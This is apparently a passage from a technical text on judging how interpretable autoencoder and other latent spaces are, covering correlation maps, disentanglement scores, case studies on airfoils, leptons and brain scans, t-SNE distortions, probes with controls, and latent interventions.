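| Unit 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
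| Unit 3 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

Unit 2 comes first only because the rows have been reordered, which is harmless because the order of latent units is arbitrary. The minus sign is arbitrary too, because a decoder can use a unit whose value falls as the feature increases as easily as one whose value rises. Many maps therefore show absolute values.

The right-hand edge's location is the position plus half the size, so it correlates with both units even though each unit encodes only one property. The column for white area adds no new information because the size determines the area. A separate table of correlations between the properties shows these overlaps.

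For a VAE, step 2 can use either the encoder's means or random draws. Locatello and colleagues use the means. *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (2026) reports a score calculated both ways, which is lower for the draws because they are noisy. The paper treats the means as the better guide to what each unit encodes, but Bonheme and Grzes found that the means can also make a nearly idle unit look informative.

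### Choosing a measure of association

Pearson correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line. If a unit has the values 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 for the five sizes of square, each value identifies one size, but the unit's Pearson correlation with size is only 0.76. Spearman's rank correlation replaces each value with its rank, from lowest to highest, and is 1 in this example. Kendall's rank correlation is the share of input pairs for which the unit and the property have the same order, minus the share for which they have opposite orders.

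Rank correlations still miss relations that fall and then rise, such as the one between a square's position and its distance from the centre, but mutual information detects these too.

The maximum mutual information differs between properties. Identifying one of 17 positions takes 4.1 bits, while identifying one of five sizes takes only 2.3, so a cell in the size column can't reach the highest values possible in the position column. Chen and colleagues therefore divide the mutual information by the property's entropy, the average number of bits needed to identify its value. For a property with discrete values, the result lies between 0 and 1.

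Mutual information is harder to estimate than a correlation. Chen and colleagues calculate it from the bell curves that a VAE's encoder produces, but most researchers sort the latent values into bins. Locatello and colleagues use 10,000 inputs and 20 bins. *Disentangling Learning Representations with Density Estimation* (2023) follows them for one data set but uses 50 bins for another.

Using too few bins caps the estimate of shared information. With ten bins, it can't exceed 3.3 bits, so even a unit that matched the position perfectly would fall short of 4.1 bits. With many bins and few inputs, chance patterns inflate the estimate. Two unrelated quantities with 20 bins each appear to share about 0.03 bits over 10,000 inputs, but about half a bit over 500.

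All these measures apply to one unit at a time. *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* (Eastwood and Williams, 2018) instead trains a model to predict each property from all the units together, and fills the map with each unit's importance for the prediction. In a linear model, a unit's importance is the absolute value of its weight, once the inputs are on a common scale. In a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, it depends on how often the trees split the data by that unit.

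A map of importances can differ from a map of pairs. Suppose a property is yes or no equally often. One unit holds the result of a coin toss, and another records whether the property matches the toss. Neither unit alone gives any information about the property, but together they determine it, so a random forest can assign importance to both. If two units are copies of each other, a map of pairs shows both as strong, while a predictor may rely on one and give the other no importance.

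Importances also depend on the type of predictor. Eastwood and Williams trained a VAE on pictures of a teapot that varied in orientation and colour. The VAE's disentanglement score, which they calculate from the importances, was 0.67 with a linear predictor and 0.86 with a random forest. Because importances are relative, the score can be high even when the prediction is poor, so they also report the prediction error.

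### Other pictures of a latent space

A table that correlates latent units with each other looks much like a feature-correlation map, but it shows only whether the units vary together, not what they encode. In the earlier example of two rotated factors, this table shows no correlation between the units, although the feature-correlation map shows that each unit mixes both factors.

Researchers also plot the inputs as points in the plane of two latent units and colour the points by a property such as size. These scatter plots can reveal patterns that a correlation coefficient misses. If an encoder arranges inputs by size along a spiral, size may have almost no correlation with either unit, but the colour will still change smoothly along the spiral. However, each plot covers only two units and one property, so plotting every pair of ten units for five properties would take 225 plots.

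In a latent traversal, researchers change one latent unit, hold the others fixed and look at the decoder's output. A traversal therefore describes the decoder, while a feature-correlation map describes the encoder, and the two can disagree. In the earlier example, where the decoder ignored one of the autoencoder's two size units, both units would appear in the map, but changing the ignored one would not change the output picture.

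In *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders*, Müller, Roschmann and colleagues (2023) combine the two methods to find shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in a particular data set but have nothing to do with the task. They encode the whole data set with a β-VAE and rank the latent units by how well they separate the classes. One ranking is based on how the distribution of a unit's values differs between classes, and another on the weights of a linear classifier. A person then looks at traversals of the highest-ranked units and decides whether each encodes a legitimate feature.

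In a set of lemon photographs, one of the highest-ranked units controlled the zoom. Close-ups tended to be labelled "bad quality" and distant shots "good quality", so a classifier could have done well by using zoom as a shortcut. In all six data sets that Müller and colleagues tested, the unit encoding the shortcut was among the top three in both rankings.

A traversal still needs a person to interpret it, and one unit may change several things at once. In a set of chest X-rays, the unit that encoded the patient's position also changed the appearance of the lungs. Chen and colleagues report that a moustache and glasses share one unit in their traversals of faces. They also moved units up to six standard deviations from the mean, where hardly any training faces lay. Müller and colleagues keep each unit between its lowest and highest values in the data, and check their interpretation against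 real images with extreme values of the unit.

### What a clean map supports

A map is clean if each unit is strongly associated with only one property and each property with only one unit. Such a map directly supports one of the five claims about interpreting a latent space, the claim of association, at least for inputs like those in the sample.

A clean map is evidence of separation only for the properties in its columns. A unit that follows size may also follow background brightness, but the map cannot show this if nobody recorded it. The choice of columns also affects whether the map looks clean, as it did for the units that held the locations of the square's two edges.

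Sufficiency, generation and use need other evidence. Two perfectly labelled units may, for example, belong to a network that loses most of the image.

### Turning a map into a score

Researchers who compare many networks usually reduce each map to a single number. The following map gives mutual information in bits for three latent units and two properties, each with an entropy of 2 bits:

| | Size | Position |
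|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Unit 2 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Unit 3 | 0 | 0.8 |

The mutual information gap (MIG), which Chen and colleagues introduced, works column by column. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) describes it as two steps, filling in the map and then comparing the top two entries for each property. For $K$ properties $s_1,\dots,s_K$, the score is

$$\text{MIG}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{I(z_{a};s_k)-I(z_{b};s_k)}{H(s_k)}$$

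where $z_a$ is the unit with the most information about $s_k$, $z_b$ is the runner-up, and $H(s_k)$ is the property's entropy. In the example, the gap for size is $(1.6-0)/2=0.8$ and the gap for position is $(0.9-0.8)/2=0.05$. The average is 0.425.

Eastwood and Williams propose three scores, for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, which later researchers call DCI. The disentanglement score works row by row. If $R_{ij}$ is the importance of unit $i$ for property $j$, the score of the unit is

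$$D_i=1+\sum_{j=1}^{K}P_{ij}\log_K P_{ij},\qquad P_{ij}=\frac{R_{ij}}{\sum_k R_{ik}}$$

The sum is the negative of an entropy, and terms where $P_{ij}$ is zero count as zero. A unit that is important for only one property scores 1, and a unit equally important for all of them scores 0. The overall score is the average of the unit scores, weighted by each unit's total importance, so units with little importance barely affect it.

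With the mutual information values as importances, all three units in the example have a disentanglement score of 1, and so does the whole map. The gap is low because two units share the information about position, but this sharing does not lower the disentanglement score, since neither unit holds any information about size. It does lower completeness, which applies the same formula to the columns, with the number of units as the base of the logarithm. Completeness is 1 for size and 0.37 for position, an average of 0.69.

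The gap can miss the opposite fault, where one unit encodes several properties. If unit 1 held 1.6 bits about each property and the other units held nothing, the gap would be 0.8 for both properties, but the disentanglement score would be 0. *FAVAE* (2019) reports this problem for simple data that one latent unit can reconstruct. With such data, a large $\beta$ gathers all the factors in that unit and the gap rises, so the paper excluded these cases from its experiments.

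Splitting a property across units is not always a defect. The teapot's azimuth, its direction on a full circle, needs two units for the same reason as the position of the square that travels round a ring. If one unit holds the azimuth's sine and the other its cosine, both carry equal information about it, so the gap is 0 even though this may be the best available encoding. Even the model with the highest completeness score in Eastwood and Williams's experiment spread the azimuth over three units.

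Locatello and colleagues treat the map and the formula applied to it as separate choices and test every combination, including the mutual information map with the DCI formula, as in the example above. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing both choices, and a network can count as disentangled by one score but not by another.

### A map of wing shapes

In *Latent Space Correlation for Interpretable Airfoil Parameterization Using Variational Autoencoders*, Swannet, Varriale and Doan (2024) built a map for engineers who design airfoils, the cross-sections of wings. They trained a VAE with eight latent units on 75% of 1,619 airfoils from a public database, and compared the units with 14 geometric and five aerodynamic properties.

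To make the map, they moved each latent unit up to two standard deviations either side of its mean, held the others at their means, and measured the airfoils that the decoder produced. They did not encode held-out airfoils for it. These are some of the Pearson correlations, with the rows reordered. Camber is the curvature of the airfoil's centre line, the upper crest is the highest point of the upper surface, and the lift slope is the rate at which lift grows as the wing tilts upwards.

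| Unit | Maximum thickness | Maximum camber | Position of maximum camber | Position of upper crest | Lift slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z3 | 0.94 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.21 | 0.96 |
| z4 | 0.02 | 0.94 | −0.35 | −0.10 | 0.06 |
| z1 | 0.28 | −0.01 | 0.69 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| z7 | 0.07 | 0.04 | −0.33 | −0.86 | 0.11 |
| z0 | −0.03 | −0.06 | −0.08 | −0.30 | 0.12 |
| z2 | 0.04 | −0.02 | −0.24 | −0.13 | −0.02 |
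| z5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| z6 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Swannet and colleagues conclude that z3 captures thickness, z4 captures camber, and z5 and z6 are inactive. Fixing the inactive units at their means did not affect the reconstructions, so six units are enough. This evidence comes from the reconstructions rather than the correlation map.

Because the decoder produced the airfoils, a designer can also use the map to adjust them. Increasing z3, for example, will make the airfoil thicker. However, the map does not directly show how z3 varies across the real airfoils in the database, where thickness and camber may be related.

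The units separate thickness from camber quite well, but they don't separate every property. The position of maximum thickness, for example, correlates with three units, at 0.55 with z3, −0.39 with z4 and −0.62 with z7. z3 also has a correlation of 0.96 with the lift slope, but this isn't a separate finding, because Swannet and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between thickness and lift slope themselves.

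The map was repeated with rank correlations and mutual information, and with 500 random combinations of latent values. In the random sample, the strongest correlations remained strong, such as the 0.95 between z3 and thickness, but some weaker ones did not hold. The correlation between z1 and the curvature at the lower crest changed from 0.47 to −0.17, so a designer should not rely on it.

Rank correlations worked badly on the traversals. Spearman's correlation with thickness was only 0.56 for z3, and it was 0.33 for z7, whose Pearson correlation with thickness was 0.07. Ranks don't reflect the size of a change, so the slight effects of other units on thickness counted almost as much as the large effect of z3. In the random sample, where all the units varied at once, Spearman's correlation between z3 and thickness was 0.96.

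The mutual information estimates did not fall to zero for the inactive units. In the traversal data, the estimate between the inactive unit z5 and the angle at the wing's trailing edge was 0.07, higher than for many pairs that involve active units. A small value in such a map may therefore reflect only the estimation method.

### Two units for nine properties of leptons

Kitagawa, Nishimura and Otsuka (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Leptonic Correlations with Flow Matching and Autoencoders*, used an autoencoder to look for unknown relations between the properties of leptons, a family of particles that includes electrons and neutrinos. A generative model produced about three million sets of parameters for a theory of neutrino masses. For each set that roughly matched experimental measurements, they calculated nine properties: three neutrino masses, three mixing angles, and three phases, which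 are angles related to differences between matter and antimatter. They then trained the autoencoder, which had two latent units, on these 956,607 cases.

Kitagawa and colleagues chose two units mainly so that they could plot the latent space. They point out that this "does not imply" that the data have exactly two intrinsic dimensions, and report similar clusters with three units. In the plot, the 640 cases that matched the measurements best fell into four clusters. Within each cluster, they fitted a quadratic function of both latent units to each property and calculated $R^2$, the share of the property's variance that the function explains:

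| Property | Cluster 0 | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightest neutrino mass | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| Dirac phase | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.29 |
| Majorana phase α21 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Mixing angle θ12 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

This map is unusual because its columns are clusters and each cell combines both latent units, so it cannot show which unit varies with which property. But rotating or stretching the latent plane would not change its values, since a quadratic function of the new coordinates could fit the data equally well.

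The $R^2$ values do not show which properties distinguish the clusters. The lightest mass has a similar range in all four clusters but changes smoothly with the latent units inside each one. The Dirac phase differs clearly between clusters, yet the quadratic function explains little of its variation inside clusters 1 and 3. A scatter plot coloured by the phase would show the difference between clusters, while the table shows the poor fit inside those two.

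Kitagawa and colleagues also warn against reading the low values for the mixing angles as large errors. They had selected cases that matched the measured angles, so little variation remained to explain. They had also rescaled the masses and phases but not the angles, which may have made the angles count for less in training. A narrow range is a less convincing explanation for α21, which varied by more than 1.4 radians in every cluster.

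The researchers do not name the latent units. They write that the units have no unique physical meaning because their values and directions can change when the autoencoder is retrained. Instead, they use the units to find relations among the properties. In clusters 0 and 2, the cases lie near a surface that connects the lightest mass, the Dirac phase and an effective mass that physicists hope to measure in a rare nuclear decay. Future measurements that fall away from this surface would count against the cluster, even if each is within its own allowed range.

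Any three properties that two latent units predict accurately must lie near a surface, so the finding is which three properties the units predict. Some of the relations also follow partly from existing measurements. In clusters 1 and 3, the three properties include the lightest mass and the sum of all three masses. The measured differences between the squared masses already relate the other two masses, and therefore the sum, to the lightest. Kitagawa and colleagues present the relations as properties of the cases they generated, which depend on the parameter ranges they chose, and not as general predictions of the theory.

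## What a correlation map cannot establish

A bright cell in a feature-correlation map does not establish that the unit represents the property or that the network uses it. The correlation may be due to chance, the unit may follow a related property instead, or the network's output may not depend on the property. A cell can also be dark even when the unit and the property are perfectly related.

### Correlations that arise by chance

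Suppose a researcher encodes 100 inputs with 50 latent units and compares the units with 20 unrelated properties, producing a map of 1,000 correlations. With 100 inputs, a correlation passes the usual 5% test if it is further from zero than about 0.20, so about 50 of 1,000 independent pairs will pass. The largest correlation will be about 0.33. If the researcher had tested only one unrelated pair, the chance of a correlation that strong would have been less than one in a thousand.

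One remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, which raises the threshold to about 0.39 but also misses real correlations below it. Another is to shuffle the inputs' property records, so that each input gets the properties of another, and recalculate the whole map. Repeating this many times shows how large the largest correlation tends to be by chance. Shuffling whole records preserves the correlations between properties, which the division ignores.

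With more inputs, chance correlations shrink, but so does the threshold for significance. Gorriz, Segovia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Latent Space Projections and Atlases, a Cautionary Tale in Deep Neuroimaging* that with 300 inputs, a correlation just above 0.11 is significant, although it accounts for only about 1.2% of the variance. With 10,000 inputs, a correlation of 0.02 is enough to be significant.

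They also warn against circular analysis, which uses the same data to choose a result and to test it. Picking the brightest of the 1,000 cells and reporting its correlation of 0.33 would be circular. On 100 new inputs, the same pair would probably have a correlation between −0.2 and 0.2.

### Borrowed and hidden correlations

A unit can correlate with one property only because it encodes another, related one. Suppose size and position have a correlation of 0.8 in a set of squares, because most of the large squares are on the right. A unit that equals the size exactly will then have a correlation of 0.8 with position. If nobody recorded size, position will look like the obvious label for the unit.

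Recording both properties may not be enough to identify which one the unit encodes. Suppose the position measurements are exact, but the size measurements are noisy and correlate at only 0.7 with true size. The unit then has a correlation of 0.7 with recorded size and 0.8 with position, so the brighter cell is the one for position, which the unit doesn't encode. A common correction is to remove what recorded size explains from both the unit's values and position, then correlate the remainders. Here that leaves a correlation of 0.69 with position, so the wrong label still looks well supported. Drawing new squares whose size and position vary independently would show which property the unit encodes, but few researchers can do the equivalent with patients or historical records.

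Dark cells are no more reliable, because a near-zero correlation can depend on which inputs the researcher chose. In an earlier example, a unit held the square of a position between −2 and 2, and its Pearson correlation with position was zero. If the researcher samples only the positions 0, 1 and 2, the same unit's correlation with position is 0.96, even though the encoder has not changed.

### A map of 818 brain scans

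Gorriz and colleagues built their map from 818 scans in a public database on Alzheimer's disease. The scans came from 229 people with normal cognition, 252 with mild cognitive impairment, 149 whose impairment progressed to Alzheimer's, and 188 who already had the disease. Standard software extracted the grey matter from each scan, aligned it to a common template and smoothed it with an 8-millimetre filter. The researchers then trained a separate autoencoder for each comparison between groups. Each autoencoder compressed the images through three convolutional layers, which apply the same small sets of weights at every position.

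The latent space has 64 × 16 × 19 × 16 values, or 311,296, although the article calls it compact. The input has 121 × 145 × 121 voxels (three-dimensional pixels), or 2,122,945, so the latent layer is about 15% of the input's size. Even this figure overstates the constraint, because many voxels contain no grey matter and smoothing makes neighbouring voxels nearly identical. A linear autoencoder with 817 units could reproduce all 818 scans exactly, for the same reason that 84 units were enough for the 85 squares.

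A layer this wide barely limits which properties the network can keep. Each latent value also depends on a cube of the input only 15 voxels wide, so no single value can summarise the whole brain. The low reconstruction error that Gorriz and colleagues report is consistent with a useful latent space, but the error would be just as low if the network had mostly learned to store small patches of tissue.

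Gorriz and colleagues compressed the data mainly after the autoencoder had processed it. They used four projection methods to reduce each layer's activations to a few numbers per person, then correlated these numbers with the average grey matter in 116 brain regions. PCA, t-SNE and UMAP ignore the diagnoses, while partial least squares (PLS) looks for directions that vary with them. The decoder never receives the projected numbers, so their correlations cannot show what the autoencoder uses.

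To go beyond correlation, Gorriz and colleagues also tested whether each pairing of a projected number with a region could separate the diagnostic groups. They fitted linear classifiers to all the data, holding none back, and added a safety margin to the error. In general form, the bound is

$$R(f)\le R_{\text{emp}}(f)+\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $R$ is the true error rate, $R_{\text{emp}}$ the observed one, $n$ the number of people, $\delta$ the accepted risk that the bound is wrong, and $C$ a constant that grows with the classifier's flexibility. A region counted as significant if the bound was below 0.5, the error rate of guessing between two groups. With $C=1$, $n=300$ and $\delta=0.05$, the margin is 0.07, so the observed error would have to be below 0.43.

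These are the numbers of significant regions, out of 116, for the three projected coordinates of the latent layer:

| Projection | Normal cognition against Alzheimer's | Normal cognition against mild impairment |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | 116, 116, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| PLS | 116, 116, 116 | 116, 116, 116 |
| t-SNE | 65, 70, 73 | 7, 11, 11 |
| UMAP | 68, 82, 76 | at most 3 |

The PLS row is a good example of circular analysis. PLS uses the diagnoses to choose its directions, so those directions are expected to separate the diagnoses. Gorriz and colleagues attribute the perfect scores to overfitting. Their bound did not detect the overfitting, presumably because the margin accounts for the flexibility of the final classifier but not for the earlier use of the diagnoses.

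PCA's all-or-nothing pattern also makes it hard to draw conclusions about particular regions. If a projected coordinate separates patients from healthy people on its own, every region paired with it may pass the test, whether or not the disease affects that region.

Gorriz and colleagues consider t-SNE and UMAP better than PCA at detecting early disease. But for mild impairment, only 63 of the 1,044 t-SNE tests across all three layers (6%) were significant, and most of the significant regions differed from one layer or coordinate to the next. They note that earlier studies had linked several of these regions to Alzheimer's, but this is weak support because the list of significant regions is long and ranges from the cerebellum to the frontal lobe. They present the method as a way to generate hypotheses, and write that patterns which look meaningful in a t-SNE plot may fail under statistical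 testing.

They also warn about comparing two whole-brain maps, such as a map of the regions that influence a model and a map of known differences between patients and healthy people. In smooth data, neighbouring voxels are not independent observations. If smoothing left each map with only 20 independent patches, two unrelated maps would have a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, in about one in 40 comparisons, however many voxels they had. Researchers often regard a correlation of about 0.5 as moderate agreement.

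Two maps with a correlation of 0.5 can also have little anatomical overlap. If their values follow a bivariate normal distribution, only about a third of the brightest 10% of voxels in one map are among the brightest 10% in the other. Gorriz and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the overlap directly, checking that the result holds across different parts of the data, and comparing the result with independent anatomical or clinical evidence.

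### Distances and clusters in a flat picture

The t-SNE and UMAP results have a further problem, which comes from the projections themselves. For every point $i$, t-SNE turns the distances $d_{ij}$ to the other points into neighbour probabilities:

$$p_{j|i}=\frac{\exp(-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

The method sets each $\sigma_i$ so that all points have roughly the same effective number of neighbours. It then arranges the points in the plane so that the neighbour probabilities there, calculated with a different formula, match the original ones as closely as possible. UMAP is also designed to keep neighbours together. According to *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025), UMAP pulls them together more strongly, which makes the clusters tighter.

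The quality of a t-SNE picture depends only on the distances between its points, so rotating the finished picture does not change its quality, but it does change the correlations with the axes. Suppose a region's grey matter has a correlation of 0.8 with the horizontal axis and 0 with the vertical one. If the two coordinates are uncorrelated and equally spread, a 45-degree rotation makes both correlations 0.57 in size. The axes can be rotated freely, just as two independent latent factors could, so the "first component" of a t-SNE picture has no fixed meaning.

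The separation between clusters is unreliable too. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that adding the same constant to every squared distance leaves the t-SNE result unchanged, because the constant cancels out of the fraction above. Suppose squared distances are 1 within clusters and 9 between them, so points in different clusters are three times as far apart as points in the same cluster. Adding 99 gives squared distances of 100 and 108, or distances of 10 and about 10.4. The clusters have almost disappeared from the data, but the t-SNE plot is the same.

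Bergam and colleagues constructed such an impostor for a real data set of 2,638 cells. They also showed that adding one point can hide real clusters. A t-SNE plot clearly showed two high-dimensional clusters, but the clusters disappeared from the plot when the researchers added a point at the average of all the data.

Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, measured how much a two-dimensional picture distorts data on gene activity in individual cells. They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the full data with its 30 nearest in the picture. The average dissimilarity between the two lists was above 0.7, where 1 means no neighbours in common and 0.7 means about 14 in common. When they ranked cell types by their distance from one another, the rankings in the picture had a correlation of 0.4 or less with those in the full data. Within small groups of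 cells, the ratio of the largest distance to the smallest was 4 to 200 times as high in the picture as in the full data.

These distortions can change a conclusion. Chari and Pachter merged the same two data sets with two different methods. Both methods mixed the cells about equally well in the full data, but in the UMAP plots one result looked well mixed and the other hardly mixed.

They also built an autoencoder that forces data into any chosen two-dimensional shape, such as an elephant. On two measures of how well an embedding preserves distances, the elephant did about as well as t-SNE and UMAP, or better. The shape of a latent space can therefore reflect its designer's choice as much as the data.

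In *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) reproduced these scores but objected that they measure only distances. In t-SNE and UMAP pictures, a cell's neighbours identified its type more than 90% of the time, compared with less than 62% for the elephant and for a two-dimensional PCA. The t-SNE and UMAP pictures kept fewer than 40% of the original neighbours, but the replacements were usually of the same type. The type labels came from clustering the same data, which could have favoured methods that show clusters, so Lause and colleagues repeated the test on simulated cells with known types and reached the same conclusion.

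The two sides disagree about whether such pictures are useful for exploring data. De Bodt and colleagues, who include Kobak, defend this use and report finding an unexpected cluster of retracted papers in a plot of scientific abstracts. But they also describe a plot of human genomes in which a child with parents from two continents may appear inside one cluster instead of between two. Lause and colleagues agree with Chari and Pachter that nobody should use two-dimensional coordinates for further calculations. Correlating t-SNE coordinates with brain regions is such a calculation.

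### Information that a network holds but does not use

Suppose now that a correlation is strong, survives on new data and involves the network's own units. The network may still not use the property. Consider two units with the values

$$a_1=p+s,\qquad a_2=p-s$$

where $p$ is a square's position and $s$ its size, independent and with equal variance. The next layer computes $a_1+a_2=2p$. Both units correlate with size, at 0.71 and −0.71, and the output depends on both of them. But size cancels out of the sum, so the network does not use it.

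A linear probe would recover the size perfectly by computing $(a_1-a_2)/2$. Probes show that a simple classifier can extract information, but not whether the rest of the network uses it.

A probe needs a control even when it is used only as evidence of what a network has learned. An untrained linear layer of 84 units with random weights almost certainly keeps the 85 images of squares distinct enough for a linear probe to fit any label perfectly. The probe could read out size, position or an arbitrary number assigned to each image, although the layer has learned nothing.

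Testing a probe on new inputs catches this kind of memorising, except when the same items recur, as words do in text. A control task can detect it there. Suppose a probe uses a language model's activations to tell whether each word is a noun, and is right 95% of the time. The researcher then labels every word in the vocabulary by coin toss, keeps that label wherever the word occurs, and trains the same kind of probe on these labels. If this control probe is right 90% of the time on new text, it must have memorised the labels of individual words, because the labels have no other pattern. The original probe could then have memorised most of the nouns too. If the control probe is right only 55% of the time, memorising is a poor explanation for the original probe's 95%.

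Another control is to run the same analysis on a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people. Standard analyses found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions. The paper argues that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can similarly produce plausible explanations of untrained networks. It recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against explicit alternatives.

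A correlation between a latent unit and a label does not show that a classifier uses what the unit encodes. One of the shortcuts that Müller and colleagues found was in recordings of real and fake speech, where a VAE unit that separated the two classes encoded the silence at the start. This correlation shows that a classifier trained on these recordings could rely on the silence. To test whether a particular classifier does, someone could cut the silence and measure the classifier's accuracy again.

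### Changing a unit and encoding the result

Cutting the silence is an intervention, a deliberate change to one thing while the rest stays as it was. Leeb, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays*, developed a way to intervene on the latent units themselves. Their method, which they call latent responses, has these steps:

1. Draw a random latent point, decode it into an image, and encode that image again.
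2. Replace the value of one unit in the original point and leave the others unchanged.
3. Decode the altered point and encode its image.
4. Compare the two encodings, unit by unit.

Repeating this for many points gives a response matrix. If $f$ is the encoder, $g$ the decoder, $z$ the original point and $\tilde z$ the same point with unit $j$ replaced, then

$$M_{jk}^2=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(f_k(g(\tilde z))-f_k(g(z))\big)^2\Big]$$

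The entry $M_{jk}$ measures how strongly a change in unit $j$ shows up in unit $k$. If $M_{jj}$ is near 1, the encoder can recover the new value of unit $j$ from the picture. If it is near 0, the encoder could not detect any effect of the change on the picture.

An earlier example had an autoencoder with two units for size, one of which the decoder ignored. Suppose that both units are on the same scale and that the reconstruction is perfect. The response matrix is then:

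| Unit changed | Response in size unit 1 | Response in size unit 2 | Response in position unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size unit 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Size unit 2 (ignored by the decoder) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Position unit | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Changing the first size unit changes the size of the square, and the encoder then encodes the new size in both size units. Changing the second unit has no effect.

Leeb and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in a β-VAE with 24 latent units, trained on computer-generated images of coloured objects in a room. A map of predictive importance, calculated with Eastwood and Williams's method, linked unit 4 to the object's scale. The response matrix showed that changing unit 20 altered unit 4, but changing unit 4 did not alter unit 20. A further test confirmed that it was mainly unit 20 that controlled the scale.

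For this further test, they took the replacement values only from sets of images that were the same in every factor except one. If a unit depends only on size, its value is the same for all squares that differ only in position, so replacing it with the value from another of these squares leaves the picture unchanged. The result is a map of units against properties, like those in the previous section, but each entry measures the effect of replacing a unit's value instead of a correlation.

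Units in the same latent layer do not act on each other directly. Leeb and colleagues describe unit 20 as a cause of unit 4, but this is true only of the full loop through the decoder and encoder.

Leeb and colleagues also turned the new map into a score, the share of each unit's total effect that falls on its main property, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. This score was higher than Eastwood and Williams's disentanglement score in all eight models they compared. They suggest that the older score was too low because it counts spurious correlations. But the two formulas also differ. For a unit with 80% of its weight on one of two properties and 20% on the other, the new formula gives 0.6 and the older one 0.28, so part of the gap would appear even if the two maps were identical.

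In a language model, the later layers play the decoder's role, so researchers can change the activations and see how the text changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this when they altered Claude's planned rhyme. A correlation between activations and rhymes could not have shown that changing the activations would change the rhyme. But interventions also need controls, because in Korznikov and colleagues' tests, sparse autoencoders with nearly random directions edited facts about as well as trained ones. A successful edit shows that the change was enough to alter the output, but not that the network had learned to use the edited direction.

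### Interventions outside the usual range

The main objection to interventions is that they can put a network into a state that no real input produces. Suppose two latent units each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.8. An input gives them the values −1 and −0.8, and a researcher changes the first to 2. Neither 2 nor −0.8 is unusual on its own, but when the first unit is 2, the second is normally about 1.6, with a standard deviation of 0.6, so −0.8 is four standard deviations too low. The decoder probably never received such a combination in training, so its output may reflect how it handles unfamiliar points more than what the first unit does for real inputs.

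The same thing happens when several units encode one property together. If a square travels round a ring and two units encode the cosine and sine of its angle, every real input lies on a circle of radius 1. At 45 degrees, both units are 0.71. Setting the first to 1 moves the point off the circle, so it no longer matches any angle. If the decoder draws the square at the nearest position on the ring, the encoder returns 0.82 and 0.58, so the second unit has changed even though the researcher altered only the first.

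Leeb and colleagues use this effect. Encoding the picture again tends to bring the point back among the states that real inputs produce. If two units respond to each other in this way, Leeb and colleagues suggest treating them as a single variable. A large gap between the value the researcher set and the value that comes back also suggests that the encoder does not recognise the decoder's output. However, an encoder can encode an unfamiliar picture incorrectly, and the approach was tested only on simple benchmark images, with latent spaces in which single units tend to carry single factors.

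A language model has no encoder that could check an altered state in this way. One precaution is to insert activations recorded from another real passage instead of invented ones. The inserted values have then occurred before, although their combination with the rest of the network's state may still be new. Another precaution is to start with small changes and see whether the output shifts gradually. An effect that appears only after a very large change may reflect a disrupted network more than the labeled property.

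## Why methods are hard to compare when setups differ

Interventions and controls can show what one trained network does. Researchers who develop methods also want to know which method gives the most interpretable latent space, and they usually decide by comparing scores. Suppose one paper reports a disentanglement score of 0.70 for method A, and another 0.75 for method B. The first score is the best of four training runs with ten latent units on pictures of simple shapes. The second is the best of ten runs with 20 latent units on pictures of cars.

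The setup is everything besides the method that can affect a result: the data, architecture, latent width, tuning, training length, seeds and scoring. The two papers differ in at least three of these, and any one of those differences could produce a gap of 0.05 even if A and B were the same method.

### How each part of a setup changes a score

Most disentanglement scores are averages over the factors in a data set, so a method's score depends on which factors vary in the data. Suppose a method has a mutual information gap of 0.9 for size, horizontal position and vertical position, but only 0.1 for rotation. Its average is 0.70, but it would be 0.90 on data in which nothing rotates.

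Increasing latent width can raise or lower a score. A network with spare units may split one factor between two of them, which lowers the mutual information gap. Scores that depend on the best unit tend to rise with width, because more units give more chances of a good match. In *CE-Bench*, Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025) scored SAEs partly by how differently their units respond to two contrasting stories about the same subject. With the SAE design and the language model's layer held fixed, the score rose as width increased from 4,000 to 16,000 to 65,000 latent units. They conclude that wider layers separate features better. But the SAEs' sparsity also changed with width, and the score includes a penalty based on sparsity, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of width.

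A more powerful decoder can reconstruct inputs from a more tangled latent space, so two networks with different architectures may have the same reconstruction error but differ in how clearly their units follow the factors. If a network learns some factors before others, stopping training early would leave out the later ones. Even for a single network, the score can depend heavily on the scoring procedure, as it did for the VAE trained on pictures of a teapot.

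Tuning means trying several settings and keeping the best. Even if all the settings are equally good, the best of several runs will beat the average run, because results vary with the random seed. If a method's scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.10, the best of four runs will average about 0.70, the best of ten about 0.75, and the best of 50 about 0.82. The scores in the two papers are 0.70 and 0.75, so the whole gap could come from the number of runs.

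### Small differences need many runs

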